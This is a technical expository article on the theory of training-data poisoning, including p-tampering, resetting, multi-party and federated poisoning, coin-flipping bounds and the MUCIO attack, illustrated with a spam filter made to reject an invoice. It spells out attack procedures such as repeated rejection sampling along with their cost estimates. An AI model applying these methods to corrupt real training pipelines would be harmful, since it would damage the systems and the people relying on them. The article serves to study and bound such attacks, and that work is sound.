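The value v(z) for the message that goes into the training set is the value of u for the next one. The numerator of each factor therefore cancels the denominator of the following factor. When all n factors are multiplied together, only the first denominator and the last numerator remain, so the attack makes each training set T exactly

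(1 − p + p·f(T)) / (1 − p + p·μ)

times as likely as it was before. One-rejection sampling, with its factor 1 + p(v(z) − u), allows no such cancellation, which is why its analysis was so much harder.

Averaging f with these new weights gives the mean under attack:

μ + p · Var(f) / (1 − p + pμ).

For a yes-or-no property, the variance is μ(1 − μ) and the expression simplifies to μ/(1 − p + pμ). With μ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11. An adversary who supplies a tenth of the training data raises the chance that the filter loses the invoice from 10% to about 11%. For any learner, the odds of failure (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p). To double a small probability of failure, the adversary must control slightly more than half of the data.

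Part of this result was already known. For yes-or-no properties, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had reached the same bound in 2017 with a greedy attack that draws many candidates for each position. For other functions, they had used an idea from the literature on Santha–Vazirani sources to show that some tampering strategy produces the reweighted training sets, but they couldn't carry it out efficiently. The new rule produces these training sets in polynomial time.

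The gain is always at least p · Var(f), and according to Mahloujifar and colleagues, no attack can guarantee a larger constant multiple of p · Var(f) for every function. This limit is tight only when μ is close to 1, and a stronger guarantee is possible when failures are rare.

### Estimating the partial averages

No efficient algorithm can compute partial averages exactly in general, so the adversary has to estimate them. To estimate v(z), it adds z to the messages already in place, completes the training set with honest draws, trains the learner and notes whether the filter rejects the invoice. It repeats these steps many times and uses the fraction of rejections as its estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10 · ln(2/ξ)/ξ² repetitions give an estimate within ξ of the true value with probability at least 1 − ξ.

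An error in the estimate slightly changes the probability of inserting each message, and these changes can accumulate over n messages, so the error ξ must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. In the example with μ = p = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the ideal gain is about 0.0099. To be sure of losing no more than 0.001 of it, the adversary needs estimates accurate to about one part in a million, which by the formula takes more than 10¹⁴ training runs per estimate. The formula probably greatly overestimates the number of runs needed, but "polynomial time" here clearly does not mean that anyone could run the attack on a real system. One-rejection sampling guarantees a somewhat smaller gain but takes far less computation.

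In the efficient version of the attack, the adversary rejects at most a fixed number of candidates, then inserts a fresh draw. The average probability of rejection is at most 1/(2 − p), so with p = 0.1 the chance of twenty rejections in a row is below three in a million.

If the bad property is that the filter's risk exceeds ε, the adversary must also estimate the risk by testing each trained filter on a sample of messages. A sample cannot reliably distinguish a risk just above ε from one just below it, so the efficient attack's guarantee is about the probability that the risk exceeds 0.99ε.

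### Resetting and randomness from blockchains

Some adversaries cannot choose a replacement freely and can only discard an example and accept the next one drawn from the honest source. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this *p-resetting*. One-rejection sampling is a p-resetting attack, since the adversary either keeps the current example or takes one fresh draw.

Under the improved resetting rule, the adversary discards z with probability (1 − v(z))/(1 + pu), which is slightly lower than the probability 1 − v(z) under one-rejection sampling. This adjustment restores the cancellation. Each message becomes (1 + p·v(z))/(1 + p·u) times as likely, and the mean of f rises by p · Var(f)/(1 + pμ). For a yes-or-no property, resetting multiplies the odds of failure by 1 + p, while tampering multiplies them by 1/(1 − p). These factors are nearly equal when p is small, but resetting can at most double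 the odds, even if the adversary has a turn at every position.

| Initial probability μ | p | After p-tampering | After p-resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.11% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.98% | 1.49% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 9.17% | 1.88% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10.99% | 10.89% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 18.18% | 14.29% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 52.63% | 17.43% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 52.63% | 52.38% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.67% | 60.00% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 90.91% | 65.52% |

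Iddo Bentov, Ariel Gabizon and David Zuckerman had studied resetting in 2016 in connection with Bitcoin. Blockchain blocks contain unpredictable data, so they could serve as a public source of randomness, for example in a lottery. But a miner with a fraction p of the network's computing power finds the next block with probability p, and can discard it and wait for another if the miner dislikes its effect on the lottery. Bentov and colleagues showed that such a miner can bias any balanced yes-or-no function of uniformly random blocks by p/12. The rule of Mahloujifar and colleagues achieves a bias of p/(4 + 2p) in the same case, about three times as much for small p, and works for blocks with any distribution. It runs in time polynomial in the length of a block, while the earlier attack took exponential time.

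Resetting is also harder to notice in the data. If a fraction ε of honest messages carry wrong labels, a tampering adversary can raise this to about ε + p by inserting a mislabelled message whenever it has a turn. With resetting, the fraction is at most (1 + p)ε, as Mahloujifar and colleagues observe, because each turn gives the adversary only two honest draws to choose from. Resetting also needs few spare messages, since a pool of about (1 + p)n honest examples is enough to assemble the poisoned training set.

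### Random positions and chosen positions

With p = 0.03, a p-tampering adversary controls about 300 of the 10,000 messages. An offline adversary who chooses which 303 messages to replace can raise the probability of rejecting the invoice from 1% to 99% against any deterministic learner. The tampering rule raises it to 1.03%.

Much of this difference is unavoidable, because a bad property can depend on a single example. Suppose that the learner looks only at the first training message, and rejects the invoice exactly when that message advertises a certain watch. Such advertisements make up 1% of the mail. An adversary who chooses positions replaces the first message and succeeds every time. A p-tampering adversary controls the first message with probability 0.03. Otherwise the message is honest, so the probability of rejection is at most 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or just under 4%. The adversary's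 other 300 or so turns have no effect. More training data would not help it either, since its chance of controlling the first message is p for every n. Therefore no attack with random positions can guarantee a gain of more than order p for all bad properties.

A less artificial filter might reject the invoice only if its training set contains no other invoice from the same supplier. If honest training sets contain 4.6 such invoices on average, about 1% of them contain none. An adversary who chooses positions can replace up to ten of these invoices, which is enough to remove them all from more than 99% of honest training sets. At random positions, the adversary can only keep them out of its own 300 messages. The other 9,700 still contain about 4.5 on average, so the probability of rejection rises only to about 1.15%. This is approximately μ^(1−p), a level that a later attack guarantees for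 every bad property.

Tampering at random positions is not always so weak. Recall the learner that rejects the invoice when more than 5,116 of its 10,000 training messages have attachments. Every message counts equally, so it hardly matters which ones the adversary controls. With p = 0.03, an adversary that puts an attachment on every message it inserts raises the probability of rejection from 1% to about 75%. The improved tampering rule would again raise it only to 1.03%, because that rule has the same effect on every property with the same initial probability. An adversary who understands the learner may do far better. However, an adversary that wants a high risk on random messages, instead of one lost invoice, is more limited, because p-tampering does not prevent PAC learning when some available hypothesis fits the data perfectly.

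The proofs for p-tampering are biasing arguments about random processes. They track the mean of f from one message to the next, and they use neither the concentration inequality nor the fact that most training sets lie close to the bad region. They use Hoeffding's inequality only to decide how many samples an estimate requires. The ideal bound does not depend on n, so it holds for training sets of any size. The arguments also extend to sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, as long as the source draws later items in response to the tampered ones.

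They do require the coin tosses to be independent. The factor for each message combines an honest draw and an adversarial one in the proportions 1 − p and p, and these proportions must hold whatever happened at the earlier positions. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) point out in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* that they no longer hold when an adversary takes over whole contributors. If a hostile contributor supplies 500 messages in a row, an adversary who controls the first also controls the other 499.

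## Poisoning by corrupted data providers

Suppose 20 companies each supply 500 of the spam filter's 10,000 training messages, and an adversary has taken over two of the companies. The adversary controls a tenth of the data, as it would on average under p-tampering with p = 0.1, but its messages arrive in two large blocks. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) designed an attack for this situation in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*. The attack is also stronger than the p-tampering rule when the positions are random.

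### The (k, p)-poisoning model

In their model, m data providers take turns sending messages that everyone can read. A fixed function called the *aggregator*, which plays the role of the learner, then turns the whole sequence into a trained model. Each provider draws from its own distribution, and a message may be one training example or a large batch.

Before the first message, the adversary picks k of the m providers to corrupt. Whenever one of them is due to send a message, the adversary chooses the message's distribution based on everything sent so far. This distribution must lie within *statistical distance* p of the honest one, which means that no set of possible messages may gain or lose more than p in probability. With p = 1, the adversary can choose any distribution. This is what cryptographers call static corruption of k parties. With k = m, the adversary can alter every provider's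 messages, but only within distance p. This case includes p-tampering, in which the adversary gets to choose each message with probability p and otherwise lets the honest one through, so the distribution stays within distance p. Intermediate values of p describe an adversary that wants its data to look normal, or that controls only part of the process of collecting a provider's data.

The limit applies to each message separately. If a corrupted company sends 500 messages and each is within distance 0.01 of an honest one, the 500 together can still be very far from an honest batch. To keep the whole batch inconspicuous, one can count it as a single message so that the limit applies to all of it, and the results below still hold.

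Let q stand for pk/m. For any bad property with initial probability μ, and any deterministic aggregator, there is an online attack that raises the probability to at least

μ^(1 − q),

up to an error ε that the adversary can make as small as it likes. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the total length of the messages. The attack is clean-label as long as the honest data contain no wrong labels, because the adversary only sends messages that the provider might honestly have sent.

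Take μ = 0.01 and p = 1. Corrupting half of the providers raises the probability of losing the invoice to 0.1. Corrupting a tenth of them, as with the two companies, raises it to 0.01^0.9, or about 0.016. The probability grows by a larger factor when the failure is rarer. For example, corrupting half of the providers turns a one-in-a-million failure into a one-in-a-thousand failure. But the guarantee is modest compared with that for an offline adversary who chooses which messages to replace. The bound guarantees raising a 1% failure probability to 50% only if the adversary corrupts about 85% of the providers.

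In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues state a larger increase in the probability, q(1 − μ), which would raise the invoice's probability from 1% to 10.9% with only two corrupt companies. The proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction, and an example below contradicts the result. The 2019 paper has the correct bound.

### Correlated positions

For a given training set T, let ρᵢ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of T's message at position i when it controls that position. If the adversary controls the positions in a set S, it multiplies the probability of T by the product of the ρᵢ over all i in S. S is random, so the analysis requires the average of this product.

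When independent coin tosses decide which positions the adversary controls, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and each average is 1 − p + pρᵢ. The proof for the p-tampering rule depends on this equality, which fails when control of the positions is correlated. Take two positions with ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 2, each controlled by the adversary with probability 1/2. If the coin tosses are independent, the average product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If both positions belong to the same provider, the product is either 4 or 1, and the average is 2.5. If they belong to two providers, exactly one of which is corrupt, the product is always 2.

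However, the average logarithm is ln 2 in all three cases. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum depends only on how likely each term is to appear, not on which terms appear together. The geometric mean of the product (the exponential of its average logarithm) is therefore 2 in each case, and the ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean. The new proof relies on these two facts.

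### Repeated rejection sampling

On each of its turns, the adversary does the following:

1. Draw a candidate message z from the provider's honest distribution, and draw honest messages for all later positions.
2. Train the model on the completed data.
3. If the bad property holds, send z. If not, discard everything and return to step 1.

The adversary in this attack keeps trying after a failure, whereas in the older attack, one-rejection sampling, it sends an untested message after a single failure. It always draws the later messages as if everyone were honest, so it does not need to know which later turns it will control.

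As before, let u be the partial average before the message (the probability of the bad property given the data so far) and v(z) the partial average after z. The adversary sends z on the first attempt with probability v(z) times the honest probability of z. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − u, and the process then starts again. Overall, z is therefore v(z)/u times as likely as under honest sampling.

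If an adversary controlled all n positions, multiplying the factors v(z)/u along a training set T would cancel every partial average except the first and the last. This would leave f(T)/μ, where f(T) is 1 if T has the bad property and 0 otherwise. Every bad training set would therefore become 1/μ times as likely, or 100 times in the invoice example, and the others would never occur.

The real adversary controls only some positions. These are chosen by picking k of the m providers at random and then giving the adversary control of each of their messages independently with probability p. Every message belongs to one provider, so the adversary controls it with probability q = (k/m) · p, regardless of how many messages each provider sends or in what order. Mahloujifar and colleagues call a random set of positions *q-covering* if it contains each position with probability q, even if the positions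 are correlated.

For a bad training set, the n factors multiply to 1/μ, so their logarithms add up to ln(1/μ). Each logarithm counts with probability q, which makes the average logarithm of the real adversary's factor q · ln(1/μ) and the geometric mean μ^(−q). The ordinary average is at least as large. Averaged over the choice of positions, every bad training set therefore becomes at least μ^(−q) times as likely as under honest sampling. Their total probability was μ, so it is now at least

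μ · μ^(−q) = μ^(1 − q).

Suppose there are two providers and, for some bad training set, the factor of 100 is the product of 25 from one provider's messages and 4 from the other's. Corrupting one provider at random makes this training set 14.5 times as likely on average. However the factor of 100 splits, this average is at least the geometric mean, which is 10.

The bound so far is an average over all sets of k providers. At least one set must do as well as the average, and an adversary that corrupts this set before the start achieves the bound. Finding the set might be hard, but an adversary that picks k providers at random has the same guarantee, provided that the random choice counts as part of the probability. The attack also respects the limit p, because each corrupted message is an honest draw with probability 1 − p, whatever came before. (The printed proof argues instead that with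 probability 1 − p the adversary touches no message at all, which is false once a provider sends several.)

The number of attempts on a turn is 1/u on average, so the adversary needs about 100 training runs while the filter's chance of rejecting the invoice is 1%. Honest messages may later push this chance close to zero or even to exactly zero, where the sampling would never end. The polynomial-time attack therefore stops after a fixed number of attempts and sends a fresh honest message. This weakens the attack only slightly, because training sets whose partial average falls very low at some point seldom turn out bad. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that 16 · ln(2n/ε)/(ε²μ²) attempts suffice. For the invoice with ε = 0.001, this is about 2.7 trillion training runs for a single message. Most turns would need far fewer, but as with p-tampering, the proof does not show that the attack is practical.

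The argument extends to outcomes between 0 and 1, such as the filter's risk. The adversary accepts a candidate with probability equal to the outcome, which raises the average outcome by at least q/2 times the variance.

### Comparison with the p-tampering rule

Independent coin tosses are p-covering, so repeated rejection sampling also works in the p-tampering model, where it raises the probability of the bad property to at least μ^(1−p). The p-tampering rule of the previous section raises it to μ/(1 − p + pμ). This is never higher, by the same inequality between means. The weighted arithmetic mean of 1 and μ, with weights 1 − p and p, is at least their weighted geometric mean:

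1 − p + pμ ≥ μ^p.

Dividing μ by both sides gives μ/(1 − p + pμ) ≤ μ^(1−p). The difference is large when failures are rare.

| Initial probability μ | p | p-tampering rule | Repeated rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 0.00011% | 0.00040% |
| 0.0001% | 0.5 | 0.0002% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.11% | 1.58% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.98% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10.99% | 12.59% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 18.18% | 31.62% |
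| 50% | 0.1 | 52.63% | 53.59% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.67% | 70.71% |

When p = 1, no attack can guarantee more than μ^(1−k/m) against every learner. The earlier filter, which rejects the invoice only if its training data contain no other invoice from the same supplier, shows why. With 20 equal companies and μ = 0.01, each company's data lack such an invoice with probability 0.01^(1/20), or about 0.79. The two corrupt companies can always leave these invoices out, but they can't influence the other 18. The probability of rejection is therefore 0.01^(18/20), or about 1.6%, which equals the guaranteed level and is far below the 10.9% in the 2018 version.

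When the adversary controls random positions, the bound μ^(1−p) is tight only in the limit of many messages. Suppose the bad property requires all n messages to pass some test, and each honest message passes with probability μ^(1/n). An adversary that controls each position with probability p can then bring about the property with probability at most (p + (1 − p)μ^(1/n))ⁿ. With μ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, this is 10.9% for one message, 1.77% for ten and 1.60% for a hundred, and it approaches μ^(1−p) = 1.58% as n grows. A property that depends equally on many messages is the hardest for the adversary to bring about.

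This also corrects the ceiling of 1/2 + 0.35p for p-tampering with some balanced properties. Mahloujifar and colleagues quote a more general limit, which includes this ceiling, for every p between 0 and 1, but the ceiling is accurate only for small p. At p = 0.5 it would be 0.67, but repeated rejection sampling reaches 0.71 against any balanced property.

When p is below 1, the (k, p) adversary can sometimes do much better than μ^(1−pk/m), because a limit of p on statistical distance allows more changes than tampering with probability p does. In the supplier example, fewer than one message in 2,000 is an invoice from that supplier, so a corrupted company could omit all of them and still keep each message within statistical distance 0.001 of an honest one. With two corrupted companies, the probability of rejection would be 1.6% as before, whereas the theorem for p = 0.001 guarantees almost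 no increase.

### Collective coin flipping

The bound μ^(1−k/m) comes from the problem of tossing a coin jointly among people who don't trust each other. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, studied voting schemes in which hostile players can bias the result only slightly. In their model, players take turns broadcasting random values, and a fixed rule maps the full record to heads or tails. Hostile players have unlimited computing power and choose their values after seeing the earlier ones. In the poisoning setting, the players are data providers, the rule is the aggregator, and "heads" means that the trained model has the bad property.

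Ben-Or and Linial proved that the geometric mean of the best success probabilities of all k-player coalitions is at least μ^(1−k/m). This is slightly stronger than the later result about the ordinary average. But their proof uses a complicated induction, and the coalition follows an optimal strategy that no efficient algorithm can compute in general.

The efficient strategy comes from cryptography. In *Coin Flipping with Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions*, Haitner and Omri (2014) considered two parties who toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. On each turn, a cheating party picks a random continuation that ends in heads and takes its first step. If both parties cheated this way, every record ending in heads would become twice as likely. This factor of 2 is the product of the two parties' contributions, so at least one contribution is √2 or more. At least one party can therefore,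 by cheating alone, raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. This equals μ^(1−k/m) for μ = 1/2, k = 1 and m = 2.

A cheating party in a coin-tossing protocol cannot easily find such a continuation, because the messages depend on the other party's secret random choices. Haitner and Omri show that the cheating party can find one if one-way functions do not exist, so a protocol that keeps the bias below about 0.21 implies that one-way functions exist. A poisoning adversary avoids the difficulty of finding a continuation by drawing fresh data. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the strategy to any number of providers and to correlated positions, and replaced the induction with the argument from means.

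Coin-flipping research also shows how much static corruption can achieve when the property is balanced. *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* (Alon and Naor, 1993) answered a question of Ben-Or and Linial by constructing fair games in which no coalition has much more influence than its share of the players. In one construction, the players elect a leader by walking down a random tree, where a randomly assigned player chooses the branch at each node. The leader then tosses the coin. If 1% of the players are hostile, they can raise the probability of heads or of tails by at most 1.1 percentage points. The general attack guarantees an increase of 0.35 points, so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor.

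Protocols with few rounds and very short messages are weaker. In *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited*, Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and colleagues (2025) studied games in which all players send one fair random bit per round and the hostile ones see the others' bits first. In any two-round game with m players and an outcome that has probability at least 1%, a coalition of order m/log log m players, fixed in advance, can raise that probability to 99%. The coalition's share of the players shrinks toward zero as m grows. This result does not carry over to training data in general. In the supplier example, each company in effect contributes a biased bit, and the bias lets the bad property depend on all 20 companies while still having a probability of 1%. With 20 fair bits, such a property would have a probability of about one in a million.

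### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, a server sends the current model to many clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server combines the resulting *model updates*. An adversary that controls a client can send a manipulated update instead of altering the client's data. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat this as a special case of (k, p)-poisoning, which allows messages of any type and honest distributions that vary between clients and rounds.

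The adversary needs only the honest clients' updates, without their private data, even if the clients have added noise to protect privacy. Cryptographic protocols can hide individual updates and reveal only their combined effect. Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that this does not stop the attack, because the adversary can sample a possible continuation of training, starting from the central model at the end of the last round. This works if honest clients' later updates depend on the past only through that model. A client that keeps private records from one round to the next might be harder to simulate.

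To draw continuations, the adversary must also be able to sample from every provider's honest distribution, which is a strong assumption when clients' data are private. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this by comparison with encryption, where the standard definition of security lets an attacker obtain the encryption of any message it chooses, even if that seems unrealistic. They add that an adversary might learn the distributions gradually from leaked information. The comparison justifies the assumption for someone who wants a security guarantee, but an actual attacker with a poor model of the other clients might achieve much less.

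The aggregator must be deterministic, like the learner in the earlier theorems, or the adversary must be able to see its random numbers in advance, for instance because they come from a public source. The theorem also applies when the providers generate the random numbers as part of their messages. The result about mean risk holds for randomized aggregators too.

Before training starts, the adversary must also choose which providers to corrupt, so in the supplier example it cannot wait to see which companies have sent an invoice from the supplier.

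### Lower bounds for distributed learning

These attacks do not rule out reliable learning from partly hostile providers. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020), anything learnable in the ordinary PAC sense remains learnable when an adversary manipulates fewer than half of the data sources. The learner must track which source each example came from, because applying a robust training method to the merged data does not work. This result is compatible with μ^(1−k/m), since enough honest data can make μ extremely small. If μ is 10⁻¹², for example, the general attack on 40% of the sources guarantees a failure probability of only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

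Most recent work on federated learning studies how closely an algorithm can approach the best model for the honest clients when other clients are *Byzantine*, meaning that they may send anything. The main obstacle is that honest clients differ. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that a server cannot distinguish a hostile client from an honest one with unusual data. Researchers measure the differences between honest clients through their gradients, the vectors that indicate how each client would change the model. The usual condition bounds the mean squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their average by G² plus B² times the squared length of that average. Under this condition, once the hostile share k/m exceeds 1/(2 + B²), every distributed algorithm has some learning problem on which it can guarantee nothing. The limit is one half for B = 0 and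 one third for B = 1.

Some error remains even below the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the minimum error for any distributed algorithm is of order kG²/(m − (2 + B²)k). With B = 0, this is 0.125G² when 10% of the clients are hostile and 2G² when 40% are, up to a constant factor. The 2026 paper also proves matching bounds for a standard family of robust training algorithms, using an adversary that adds a small permitted error in every round, and these errors add up to a steady drift towards the wrong model. Particular problems can be easier than the worst case. For regression, *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how differences between gradients change during training and proves a convergence bound that holds for any hostile share below one half.

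*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) observes that when G = 0, the honest clients are nearly indistinguishable, so the server can exclude hostile ones as outliers. Repeated rejection sampling does not depend on differences between honest providers. It works even if they all draw from the same distribution, because each message the attacker sends is one that an honest provider could have sent. However, it requires a bad property that honest data sometimes produce, while the Byzantine bounds apply to learning problems chosen to defeat the algorithm.

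The attack is also no stronger when a Byzantine client can send arbitrary vectors, though this freedom matters for other kinds of harm. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that clients sending arbitrary vectors can damage performance on new examples more than clients that compute their gradients correctly from poisoned data. The smoothness of the loss function still constrains gradients computed from poisoned data, which limits how far they can push the model.

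## Finding the poisoned data set in polynomial time

For almost every training set, a small number of changes would make the spam filter reject the invoice, but the adversary has to find them among far too many possibilities to try them all. In cryptography, an attacker with unlimited time can break any scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key by trying every key, but the scheme is safe in practice because no real attacker has that much time. A learner might be safe from poisoning for the same reason.

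Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that a learner that fails fairly often on honest data cannot rely on the poisoned data set being computationally hard to find. In 2019, Etesami and colleagues extended the result to much rarer failures. The attacks in both papers are online, run in polynomial time and insert only correctly labelled examples. The adversary doesn't need to know how the learner works, because the adversary only trains the learner on chosen data and looks at the results.

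### Acting on differences

Both attacks track the partial average, which here is the probability that the filter will reject the invoice given the messages so far. As before, u is the partial average before a message arrives, and v(z) is its value if the next message is z. Unlike a p-tampering adversary, which can change only messages selected at random, this adversary picks the positions itself, so it needs a rule for deciding which messages are worth changing.

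Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's rule uses a threshold τ of order 1/√n:

1. If some possible message would raise the partial average by at least τ, insert the message that raises it most, whatever has arrived.
2. Otherwise, if the message that has arrived would lower the partial average by at least τ, replace it with the message that raises the partial average most.
3. Otherwise, leave the message alone.

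The replacement in case 2 never lowers the partial average. The mean of v(z) over honest messages is u, so at least one message has v(z) ≥ u.

The attack fails if the partial average, which starts at μ, ends at 0 instead of 1. Since the adversary's own changes never lower it, the untouched messages must lower it by at least μ in total. Each untouched message moves the partial average by less than τ. Their mean effect is zero or positive, because honest messages have mean effect zero and the adversary removes only harmful ones. Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's bound for steps that may depend on earlier steps, then limits the probability of a total fall of μ to

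exp(−μ²/(2nτ²)).

This equals γ when τ = μ/√(2n · ln(1/γ)).

Every change the adversary makes is worth at least τ compared with accepting an honest message. In case 1 it gains τ or more where an honest message would gain nothing on average, and in case 2 it avoids a loss of τ or more. The expected partial average cannot rise by more than 1 − μ in total, so the adversary makes at most (1 − μ)/τ changes on average. After allowing for estimation errors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody obtain an average budget of

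(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/γ)).

This budget has the same √n factor as the one in the existence theorem, but it depends on the initial probability μ through 1/μ instead of √ln(1/μ). With n = 1,000,000 and μ = γ = 0.01, the budget is about 460,000 changes, nearly half the training set. With n = 10,000, it is about 46,000, more than the number of examples.

The guarantee becomes empty once μ falls to about 1/√n. The untouched messages make the partial average drift by around τ√n, and this drift must stay below μ, or chance alone could bring the partial average to zero. The threshold τ must therefore be below μ/√n. When μ is 1/√n, τ is below 1/n and the bound on the number of changes exceeds n. For a million examples and γ = 0.01, the guarantee becomes empty at μ ≈ 0.46%. Many learners fail less often than that on honest data, so the result left open whether computational hardness could protect them.

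The budget is guaranteed to be enough against any learner, but the attack may need far fewer changes against a particular one. For example, one learner rejects the invoice when more than 5,116 of its 10,000 training messages have attachments. For this learner, the first message moves the partial average by about eight times τ, and a few hundred changes are enough.

### Acting on ratios

Etesami and colleagues' algorithm, MUCIO ("MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer"), keeps the three cases but measures each change as a ratio. Case 1 applies if some message would multiply the partial average by at least e^λ, and case 2 applies if the message that has arrived would multiply it by at most e^(−λ). A fall in the partial average from 0.02% to 0.01% may be too small to trigger the additive rule, but under the ratio rule it counts as much as a fall from 20% to 10%, since both halve the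 adversary's chances.

A message that would make the partial average zero always falls under case 1 or case 2, so the adversary never allows it. The partial average must end at 0 or 1, and since it never reaches 0, it ends at 1. An adversary who knows the partial averages exactly therefore always succeeds, and only the number of changes it makes remains to be determined.

To count them, consider ln(1/u), which starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0. At each position, its expected fall is at least

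λ · Pr[change] − λ²/2.

In case 1 this is immediate, because the adversary certainly makes a change and ln(1/u) falls by at least λ.

Outside case 1, no message multiplies u by more than e^λ. Let R be the ratio v(z)/u for an honest message z, but count any ratio below e^(−λ) as e^(−λ). Then R has mean at least 1, and ln R lies in an interval of length 2λ. Write s for the mean of ln R. Hoeffding's bound, applied to ln R − s, gives

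E[R] · e^(−s) ≤ exp((2λ)²/8) = exp(λ²/2).

Since E[R] ≥ 1, s is at least −λ²/2. It can be slightly negative because the logarithm is concave. For example, equal chances of a 3% rise and a 3% fall leave the mean unchanged but lower the mean logarithm by about 0.00045.

The calculation so far treats every large fall in ln u as a fall of exactly λ. But in those cases the adversary substitutes a message that does not lower u at all, which gains at least another λ. The substitution happens with probability Pr[change], and adding the gain gives the claimed bound.

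Summing over all n positions gives

λ · E[changes] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ),

and therefore

E[changes] ≤ ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2.

If λ is too small, the adversary spends changes on messages that hardly matter. If it is too large, the losses from untouched messages add up. The bound is smallest when its two terms are equal, at λ = √(2 · ln(1/μ)/n), where it becomes

E[changes] ≤ √(2n · ln(1/μ)).

For a million examples and μ = 0.01, this is about 3,035 changes, compared with 460,000 for the additive attack. It is exactly twice the average in the existence theorem, √(n · ln(1/μ)/2), which assumes an adversary who sees the whole training set first. The table gives the guaranteed averages for n = 1,000,000. The additive attack succeeds with probability 99%. The other two always succeed if the adversary can compute everything exactly.

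| Initial probability μ | Existence theorem (offline) | Additive attack | MUCIO with exact partial averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 589 | 9,200 | 1,177 |
| 10% | 1,073 | 46,000 | 2,146 |
| 1% | 1,517 | 460,000 | 3,035 |
| 0.01% | 2,146 | more than n | 4,292 |

Some adversaries have a fixed limit on the number of changes. Etesami and colleagues show that the idealized attack needs k or more changes with probability at most exp(nλ² − kλ)/μ. Choosing λ = k/(2n) turns this bound into exp(−k²/(4n))/μ, which equals γ when k = 2√(n · ln(1/(μγ))). This value of k is again twice the corresponding figure in the existence theorem. For a million examples with μ = γ = 0.01, k is about 6,070.

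The result also covers changes with unequal weights, for example when some contributors are harder to corrupt than others. If a change at position i has weight αᵢ, and the squares of these weights add up to n, the adversary uses the threshold λαᵢ at that position. The same bounds then apply to the total weight of the changes instead of their number.

For the learner that counts attachments, with n = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, λ is about 0.03. The first message raises or lowers the partial average by only about 2.7%, so the adversary does not change it. The adversary starts adding attachments only if the probability of rejection drops below a threshold, which rises from about 0.3% at the start to 4% halfway through, 40% with 1,000 messages left and 83% with 100 left.

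### Estimating the partial averages

As with p-tampering, the adversary has to estimate the partial averages from many training runs. MUCIO needs these estimates to be accurate in relative terms, which is difficult when the partial average is small. If that average is one in a billion, the adversary needs billions of training runs to see even a few failures.

Etesami and colleagues therefore let the adversary give up if the partial average falls below a floor, which they write as μ · e^(−a) for some number a. This rarely happens. The logarithm of the partial average falls by at most λ at a time, and its average downward drift is at most λ²/2 per message, so Azuma's inequality bounds the probability of reaching the floor by about

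n · exp(−(a − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)).

In the example with a million messages and μ = 0.01, setting a to 23 keeps this probability near 1% and makes the floor about 10⁻¹². The adversary also cannot test every possible message, so it draws a large number of honest candidates and uses the best one. This is good enough if very few honest messages would have been better.

The running time is polynomial in n, 1/μ, 1/γ and the length of a message, but the polynomials are very large. For the additive attack, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give a running time of order n¹² · ℓ/(μγ)⁵, where ℓ is the number of bits in a message. With a million examples, n¹² alone is 10⁷². The analysis of MUCIO requires the relative error of each estimate to be below γ/(24n²), even at the floor. For a million examples and γ = 0.01, each estimate would take more than 10⁴² training runs.

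A less cautious adversary could manage with far fewer. To notice that a message changes the partial average by a factor of e^λ, it needs an estimate with a relative standard error of about λ. After N training runs the relative standard error is √((1 − u)/(uN)), so the adversary needs roughly

N = (1 − u)/(uλ²)

runs. At u = 0.01, this is about 107,000 runs for a training set of 10,000 messages and about 11 million for a set of a million. If the partial average stayed near 1% and the adversary made just one estimate per message, the whole attack would take about 10⁹ runs in the smaller case and 10¹³ in the larger. At one second per run, that is 34 years of computing on one machine for the smaller set and 340,000 years for the larger. Searching for good replacements would multiply these figures.

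Attacking a small filter this way would therefore take a lot of computation but is conceivable with enough machines, but the method is impractical for a model that takes hours to train. However, an adversary who understands the learner may not need to retrain it. For the rule about attachments, for example, a standard formula for coin tosses gives the partial average directly.

### Searching near the original training set

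Etesami and colleagues proved that no attack can work efficiently against every learner using the more obvious approach of altering a few examples at a time, retraining, and stopping when the filter rejects the invoice. Their result helps explain the seemingly wasteful step of training the learner on so many data sets that have little in common with the real one.

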